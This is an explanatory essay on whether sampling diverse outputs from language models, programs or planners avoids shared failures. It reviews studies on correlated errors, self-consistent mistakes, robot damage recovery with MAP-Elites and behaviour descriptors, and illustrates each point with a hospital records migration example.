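Almeida and colleagues found a far larger effect from using two programming languages. Among 3n+1 programs with an average failure rate of 1 in 20,000, a C++ program and a Java program failed together 44,378 times less often than a single program failed. For two programs drawn from one pool that mixed languages and models, the figure was about 4,790. Independent failures would have given 20,000, so the C++ and Java programs failed together less often than chance would predict.

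The other studies found much smaller effects. Nogueira and colleagues found that using more than one language raised the realised share of the possible gain only from 0.37 to 0.44. Ron and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, where both programs had failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Much of the difference probably comes from which programs the researchers kept. Almeida and colleagues reached such a low failure rate by progressively removing the least reliable programs. A program that fails any of the 5,000 tests has a failure rate of at least 1 in 5,000, so for the average to be 1 in 20,000, at least three quarters of the remaining programs must pass every test. The huge ratio depends on a few small faults that happen not to coincide, and Almeida and colleagues warn that one remaining type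 of fault can inflate such figures. Nogueira and colleagues covered many more problems and kept programs with more serious faults.

Whether changing the language or format helps also depends on the kind of fault. A C++ program can give a wrong answer because a number grows too large for its type. Switching to Python can remove that fault, because Python's whole numbers have no such limit, but it won't correct a misreading of the problem. If the hospital's managers ask for one plan as a timetable and another as a budget, each may expose mistakes that the other hides, such as two teams booked into the same room or a month of unpaid overtime. Neither format gives the model any information about the identifiers.

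### Thirty estimates worth about one

A plan also contains estimates, such as how many records the staff can check in a day. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much it helps to average many estimates from one model. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for a rough figure that nobody can simply look up. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1.

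They divide each error into three parts:

error = the model's overall bias + its shared error on this question + the deviation of this answer

All the model's answers to a question contain the same shared error, so averaging can reduce only the deviations. If A is the variance of the shared error across questions, and B is the average variance of the deviations, the correlation between two answers is:

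ρ = A ÷ (A + B)

The effective number of answers is the number of independent answers that would be as accurate, on average, as the N that the user has:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

The correlation ρ between two answers from the same model was 0.906, so thirty answers were equivalent to 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.906), or 1.10, independent answers. More samples would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is also about 1.10. For answers from different models, ρ was 0.591, so thirty answers were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones.

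Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. If the answers had also been free of bias on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Once Fortuna and Bertalanič accounted for the error common to each question, the remaining errors in different answers were almost uncorrelated. This matches Eckhardt and Lee's account, in which the answers are drawn independently but the questions, like situations, differ in how much error they cause.

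They also tested four of the models at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, with ten answers per question. Between 0.4 and 1.0, the typical spread among a model's answers grew from 0.100 to 0.438 orders of magnitude, but the error of the average changed by about 1% at most. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, shows how this happens:

| Qwen3-4B | T = 0.4 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between answers | 0.943 | 0.892 |
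| Typical error of one answer | 2.162 | 2.188 |
| Typical error of the average of ten | 2.128 | 2.126 |

Although the correlation fell, single answers became slightly worse and the average stayed the same, so most of the extra variety was noise. A lower correlation would normally suggest more useful diversity, but for this reason Fortuna and Bertalanič never treat it by itself as evidence of diversity.

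Other changes reduced the error somewhat more. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced it by 6.6% compared with the average for teams that each used only one of those models. But none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of only the most accurate model. Nogueira and colleagues found the same for programs. Their best pair of models was correct 97% of the time, while the stronger model in that pair was correct 98% of the time alone. Giving each member of a mixed team a different estimation method, such as comparing with a known quantity or setting upper and lower limits, reduced the error by 4.6%, but this result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of prompts tested.

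The models were small or medium-sized and answered without extended reasoning, so a leading system might produce less correlated errors. Even in this study, one model had a ρ of only 0.194 on a separate set of 15 questions about objects in containers, which made its thirty answers equivalent to 4.54 independent ones. But if thirty hospital plans all assume that staff can check 5,000 records a day, the managers shouldn't treat them as thirty separate opinions.

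### Mistakes that survive resampling

Samples from one model can all agree on a wrong answer, though people often treat agreement as a sign that an answer is right. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They asked models trivia and science questions, and whenever the most likely answer was wrong, they drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. If all 15 meant the same as the original, they called the mistake a self-consistent error.

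Tan and colleagues compared nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with one billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models improve, repeated sampling may therefore expose a smaller share of their remaining mistakes. They also tested a detector that flags an answer when the samples differ in meaning. It did little or no better than guessing on self-consistent errors.

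A model that gives the same answer 15 times may still be able to give another, since 15 samples will miss an answer that has a 5% chance of appearing in each sample about 46% of the time. The low temperature also makes rare answers rarer. Some of these errors might therefore have disappeared at a higher temperature or with a prompt that asked for several possibilities.

A second model often helped. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This doesn't necessarily contradict the high correlation between different models' estimates, because the two studies measure different things. When two models both guess far too high on a Fermi question, their errors add to the correlation even if their numbers differ. Tan and colleagues count an overlap only when both models keep giving the same wrong answer, and the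 larger model would also have answered some of the questions correctly. For the hospital, a second model might well avoid a false fact about the new software but still underestimate how long the move would take.

### Why the findings on temperature differ

These results seem to conflict on whether random sampling can make outputs fail in different situations. Three differences between the experiments explain much of the conflict.

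| Study | Temperature | Outputs removed | When the outputs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almeida and colleagues | 0.5 to 1.5 | Programs that fail every test | At least one of two is right |
| Nogueira and colleagues | 0.6 | Programs that fail any of three basic tests | Most of three or five are right |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.4 to 1.0 | Answers without a readable number | Their average is close to the truth |
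| Tan and colleagues | 0.5 | Refusals | At least one of 15 differs from the wrong answer |

The studies differ most obviously in the temperatures they tried. Almeida and colleagues found their highest ratios at T = 1.5, which none of the others tested. Fortuna and Bertalanič also used top-p truncation at 0.95, which at T = 1 would leave only strategy A at the hospital's fork. Their results therefore don't rule out larger effects at higher temperatures or with weaker truncation.

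Filtering makes high temperatures look better because it removes the outputs they ruin. It can also change which models the remaining outputs come from. Fortuna and Bertalanič kept nearly every answer, so the extra errors counted against the higher temperature. The managers would filter too, by discarding plans that make no sense. They should compare the plans they keep at each temperature and count how many drafts they generated.

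The most important difference for planning is how people use the outputs. Suppose the managers draw ten plans at T = 2, where each has a 78% chance of using A, the weekend move. Plans using B or C would outnumber those using A in only about 1% of such sets, so a majority vote would almost always choose A. But 91% of the sets would contain at least one plan using B or C, which an evaluator worried about an outage could choose. Averaging also hides rare alternatives. If the true figure is 1,000 and a model's estimates centre on 10, spreading them more widely around 10 doesn't improve the average, but it might produce one estimate near 1,000, which is useful if someone can recognise it.

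The managers need only one good plan, so the results on voting and averaging probably understate how much a higher temperature could help them. But Almeida and colleagues count a pair of programs as a success if either one is right, and that standard suits the managers only if somebody can tell which plan is good.

Situations in which every draft fails, such as the mismatched identifiers, may be more common in planning than the experiments with programs suggest. Nogueira and colleagues consider contest problems a best case for independent failures, because each problem is self-contained and specifies exactly what the program must do. A request for a hospital plan leaves much of what matters unstated. Sorting plans by the situations in which they fail, rather than by their main approach, would at least show when every plan in a varied set fails in the same situation.

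## Choosing behaviour descriptors that track failure

The hospital's archive, sorted by number of stages and days of overlap, held plans that would survive an outage but none that would survive mismatched patient identifiers. A behaviour descriptor tracks a type of failure if plans in different cells tend to differ in whether they survive it. One can test this by causing that failure and checking whether the archive contains a plan that still works. Robotics researchers have done this by deliberately damaging robots.

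### A walking robot with damaged legs

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, built an archive of gaits for a six-legged robot while it was intact. Each gait is a set of 36 numbers that control how the legs move. The descriptor was the share of time each leg touches the ground, in five steps from 0 to 100%, which gives 5⁶ (15,625) cells. MAP-Elites ran for about two weeks on a simulation of the robot, tried 40 million gaits and kept the fastest one it found for each of about 13,000 cells.

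The researchers then damaged the real robot. The program that controlled it had no information about the damage, only a measurement of walking speed.

1. It starts with the simulated speeds as its predictions.
2. It tries the gait with the highest predicted speed, after adding a small bonus for uncertainty.
3. It corrects the predictions for gaits with similar leg use. If a gait with a predicted speed of 0.40 metres per second manages only 0.05, the predictions for its closest neighbours fall by nearly as much, and those for very different gaits hardly change.
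4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until a tested gait reaches 90% of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait, or until it has run 20 tests.

| Condition of the robot | Standard hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait from the archive, median (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
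| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| One leg with a makeshift repair | 0.12 | 0.30 |

With the four kinds of damage, the robot found a new gait in a median of 8 tests and 66 seconds. Only 2 of 240 runs, including those with the intact and repaired robot, reached the limit of 20 tests. Recovery was partial, since a robot with two legs missing walked at about half the speed of an intact one.

Most of the benefit came from the archive. In simulations with one leg removed, the full method reached 0.26 metres per second after 17 tests. Trying 17 gaits picked at random from the archive reached 0.21, and searching the 36 numbers without an archive reached 0.04.

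### Why leg use suited leg damage

A grid based on leg contact has cells for gaits that barely use a given leg, and the search fills many of them even if those gaits are slower than the best. When the robot lost its middle left leg, many of the gaits that still worked well were among those that had used that leg least. The descriptor also helped the robot learn from each test, because gaits that rely on the same leg tend to fail together. The designers could choose this descriptor without listing the possible injuries, because they only needed to know that the robot had six legs and that a gait could depend on any of them.

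Cully and colleagues tried ten other descriptors in simulation, including the energy used by each leg, the tilt of the body and the drift from a straight line. After 17 tests, each gave a median speed within 17% of the 0.241 metres per second achieved with leg contact. Six features drawn at random from a list of 63 gave a median of 0.232 metres per second. The researchers concluded that the choice of descriptor isn't critical.

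That conclusion needs two qualifications. Of the 63 features on the list, 48 describe individual legs, so a random draw of six would include four or five of these on average. The medians also don't show how bad the worst runs were, which matters most to anyone worried about failure. With leg contact, 95% of runs reached at least 0.19 metres per second. That threshold was 0.14 for the random features and 0.08 for the share of ground force on each leg, which was the worst of the ten alternatives.

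Still, drift from a straight line had the same median as leg contact, though it has no obvious connection with legs. An archive with thousands of gaits probably includes some that spare each leg, whatever the descriptor, but a hospital with nine plans can't count on similar coverage.

A descriptor that misses something important can keep working solutions out of the archive, as a second experiment shows. A robotic arm with eight joints had to drop a ball into a bin, and the descriptor was the final position of the gripper. For each position, the archive kept only the arrangement of joints with the most even angles. The arm succeeded in every run under 12 of 14 kinds of damage, but in only 60% and 80% of runs under the other two. In those two cases, the archive did not contain the arrangements that would have worked, which Cully and colleagues blame mainly on the descriptor. The hospital similarly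 lost the weekend plan that included an early identifier check, because that plan shared a cell with a higher-scoring weekend plan.

The robot could also try eight gaits in about a minute and measure each one, so its archive only needed to contain a good gait somewhere. The hospital managers, however, have to choose a plan before the move, and they can switch to another only if they notice in time that the first is going wrong.

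### Searching for situations instead of plans

The same kind of search can look for situations in which a fixed system fails. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) tested a robot arm that helps a person pick up a bottle. The person steers with a joystick, and the robot infers which bottle they want and moves towards it. Each scenario consisted of the positions of the bottles and five small sideways errors in the simulated person's path. The score was the time the robot took to reach the right bottle, up to ten seconds, so scenarios in which the robot did badly scored higher. In the example archive, the features were the distance between the two bottles and how far the person's steering departed from the best path.

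MAP-Elites was better at finding varied failures than random sampling or a standard optimiser that searches for a single worst case. The worst case is often uninformative, such as a person who always pushes the joystick the wrong way. Random sampling rarely produces extreme scenes. If two bottles land at random in the researchers' 25 by 20 centimetre area, they will be more than 25 centimetres apart in fewer than 1% of scenes, although 32 centimetres is possible. A search that starts from scenarios already in the archive can gradually reach these rare cases.

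Some failures were predictable, such as the robot reaching for the wrong bottle when the steering was very erratic. Surprisingly, the robot also never reached the right bottle when the bottles stood one behind the other in front of it, even with almost perfect steering. Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of the failures on a real robot and traced them to details of the tested program.

Neither feature measured whether the bottles were in line. The search could still find that failure because the scenarios specified the bottles' positions and the simulator showed what the robot did. A descriptor doesn't have to measure the cause of a failure if the search can vary the cause and the evaluator can detect the effect. But the search could not have revealed a problem with slippery bottles, since every scenario had the same kind of bottle.

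A later paper in the same field, *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024), includes a feature closer to the cause of failure: the highest probability the robot gave to any wrong goal. This separates failures in which the robot misunderstood the person from those in which it understood and still failed.

For the hospital, a search of this kind would vary the length of an outage, the share of identifiers that don't match and the number of staff off sick, then record which plans fail in each situation. If every plan failed in the same situation, the managers would know that the next plan needs to handle it. Without a simulator, they would need a person or a language model to judge each outcome. They would also have to include identifiers among the things that vary.

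### Distances between plans

Researchers in automated planning were trying to generate different plans long before language models could write them. Their planners work from a formal list of actions, each with the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, measured the distance between two plans in three ways:

| What the distance compares | What it needs |
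|---|---|
| The actions in each plan | Only the plans |
| The states that each plan passes through | A way to simulate the plans |
| The causal links, which record that one action supplies a condition that another needs | A formal model of the actions |

For actions, the distance is

distance = 1 − (number of actions in both plans ÷ number of actions in at least one)

The distance for causal links has the same form. A planner can then search for a set of plans that are all at least a chosen distance apart from each other. In tests on delivery problems, building the set one plan at a time solved many more problems than searching for the whole set at once.

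Nguyen and colleagues wanted to help a user whose preferences the planner doesn't know. They assume that plans with different actions, states or causal links are less likely to be equally attractive to the user. If so, a set of plans that varies in these basic features should also vary in features nobody has specified, such as comfort or cost, and is more likely to include a plan the user wants. They also mention failure, giving the example of a system that combines several web services and needs a backup that is unlikely to fail at the same time as the original. But their assumption is about preferences and is less convincing for failures.

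Suppose the hospital's ordinary weekend plan has four actions: back up the records, train the staff, copy the records and switch off the old system. Adding a step that checks and corrects the identifiers gives a five-action plan that shares four actions with the original, so its distance from the original is 1 − 4/5, or 0.2. Another weekend plan uses a different backup site and different trainers. It and the original share two of their six distinct actions, so its distance is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. A planner that looks for distant plans would choose the plan with new trainers over the one with the identifier check. But the plan with new trainers fails in the mismatch, as the original does, and only the plan with the check works.

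Causal links would be more useful here. Copying the records correctly requires matching identifiers. The ordinary plan assumes that the identifiers match in the starting situation, whereas the other plan uses the check to establish that they do. Listing the conditions that every plan takes from the starting situation would reveal what they all take for granted. This works only if whoever wrote the formal model included matching identifiers as a condition.

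### Plans that look different but mean the same

Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* that distances based on structure can misjudge how different two plans are. In one of their examples, two plans for moving crates between depots are identical except that one uses truck 0 and the other uses truck 1. Because the truck's name appears in most of the actions, comparing the plans by actions gives a similarity of only 0.25, although a person would call them the same plan. In another example, two plans contain the same actions but deliver the crates in a different order, so comparing them by actions rates them as identical.

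They propose comparing when and in what order plans achieve their subgoals. On this measure, the two truck plans have a similarity of 1, and the plans with different delivery orders no longer count as identical.

This is closer to how people compare plans, but it doesn't necessarily track failure. If truck 0 breaks down, the plan that uses truck 1 is the backup the depot needs. If the road is closed, both plans fail, so they are effectively duplicates. A measure of distance can therefore be right only for particular kinds of failure.

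*Behaviour Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2024) replaces a single distance with features that the user chooses, as in quality-diversity search. For a set of exploration rovers, the features might be the number of rovers used and the order in which they collect samples. The program finds a plan, identifies its cell in the feature grid, forbids that cell and looks for another plan. It continues until no valid cells remain or it runs out of resources. In one example, a set of three plans has a higher total distance between actions than another set (0.81 compared with 0.55), but covers only two cells while the other covers three.

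Unlike distances, behaviour descriptors let the user see why two plans count as different, but the user has to know which differences matter. *From Stories to Cities to Games* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2026) compares plans by who marries whom at the end of an Aladdin story, how sustainable and varied a town's land use would be, and whether Super Mario kills or avoids an enemy. The researchers chose these features themselves, acting as the experts in each field.

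### Descriptors proposed by a language model

A language model can take over part of that choice. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux, August 2026) describes a system that needs only a plain-language description of a task, such as "grasp the mug". GPT-4o, a 2024 model, received this description and a list of things the simulator can measure, such as positions and contacts. It proposed four moments in the task and four quantities to measure, which combined to give 16 descriptors, such as the position of the gripper when it first touches the mug.

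Each descriptor had its own grid. Every new motion competed for a cell in each grid, and the system drew parents for the next round from all of them. The model also wrote the test for success and three candidate scores, and the system kept the score that produced the most successes in a short trial.

The researchers compared this with two simpler versions. In one, experts wrote the score, the test for success and a single descriptor. In the other, the language model wrote all three. The table gives the average number of different successful motions over five runs, counted using the experts' descriptor.

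| Task | One descriptor from experts | One descriptor from the model | Sixteen descriptors from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a mug | 5.8 | 140.5 | 375.5 |
| Open a drawer | 113.2 | 97.0 | 334.4 |
| Turn on a tap | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Push a mug | 109.8 | 137.6 | 140.6 |

The sixteen descriptors did best or tied for best on every task, even by the experts' own measure. Garrabé and colleagues suggest that the experts' descriptors captured useful differences between finished motions but gave the search few early successes to build on. The model's descriptors filled up quickly, which gave the search more to build on. They expect the experts' version would eventually overtake an inferred one on the experts' measure if the search ran longer.

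The experts' version had one descriptor and the full system had sixteen, so the comparison doesn't show that the language model chose better features than the experts. The last two columns suggest that much of the gain on grasping and drawers came from using several descriptors at once. The results also varied a lot between runs.

The study aims for almost exactly what the hospital needs, an archive with the best chance of containing a solution to requirements that nobody has specified yet. The experiments, though, counted successful motions and measured how varied they were. The researchers didn't test whether any stored motion could get round an unexpected obstacle, whereas Cully and colleagues ran a similar test with damage. The model could also choose only from the list of quantities it received, so it couldn't have proposed a feature based on how slippery the mug was.

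### When a mismatch would be noticed

The hospital's managers could add a feature for the failure the archive missed, recording when staff would notice a mismatch of identifiers. Its three values are before any records move, after some have moved, and only after all of them have.

Adding this feature to the existing grid of nine cells would give 27 cells, and five more features with three values each would bring the total to 6,561. A robot's simulator can fill a grid of that size, but no manager could read the plans. Separate grids, like those in Garrabé and colleagues' system, need far fewer cells. The nine-cell grid stays as it is, and each new feature adds only three cells. The new grid might look like this:

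| When staff would notice a mismatch | Plan in the cell | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before any records move | Weekend move, with the identifiers checked a month ahead | 6 |
| After some records have moved | One ward a week, starting with the smallest | 6 |
| After all the records have moved | Ordinary weekend move | 7 |

The weekend plan with the early check now has its own cell, so it survives even though the check still doesn't raise its score from the evaluator. The plan in the second row would still fail, but the failure would affect only one small ward, and the old system would still be running. The managers would have time to change plans, much as the damaged robot changed gaits.

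Separate grids can, however, lose a plan that protects against both problems. The first cell holds only one plan, so a ward-by-ward plan that also checks the identifiers in advance could lose its place to the weekend version, which is vulnerable to an outage. If the managers wanted a plan with both protections, they would have to ask for it or use a combined grid. The labels could also be wrong. A plan that promises to "validate the data" may or may not compare identifiers, so the person or model assigning the label should have to point to the step that would reveal the mismatch.

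The larger problem is still that somebody had to think of mismatched identifiers first, and could then have just asked for plans that check them. A descriptor would be more useful if it also covered problems that nobody has listed. The managers could ask when each plan first tests the new system with a sample of real records. An early test could reveal mismatched identifiers, dates in the wrong format or missing allergy warnings. Leg contact worked similarly for the robot, covering shortened, unpowered and missing legs without being specific to any of them.

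Even the broader feature depends on somebody realising that the records themselves might be wrong. The things a hospital plan relies on are harder to count than a robot's legs. A language model's list of them may have the same gaps as its plans, so the managers should also ask the clerks who use the old system every day and may already be correcting patient numbers by hand.
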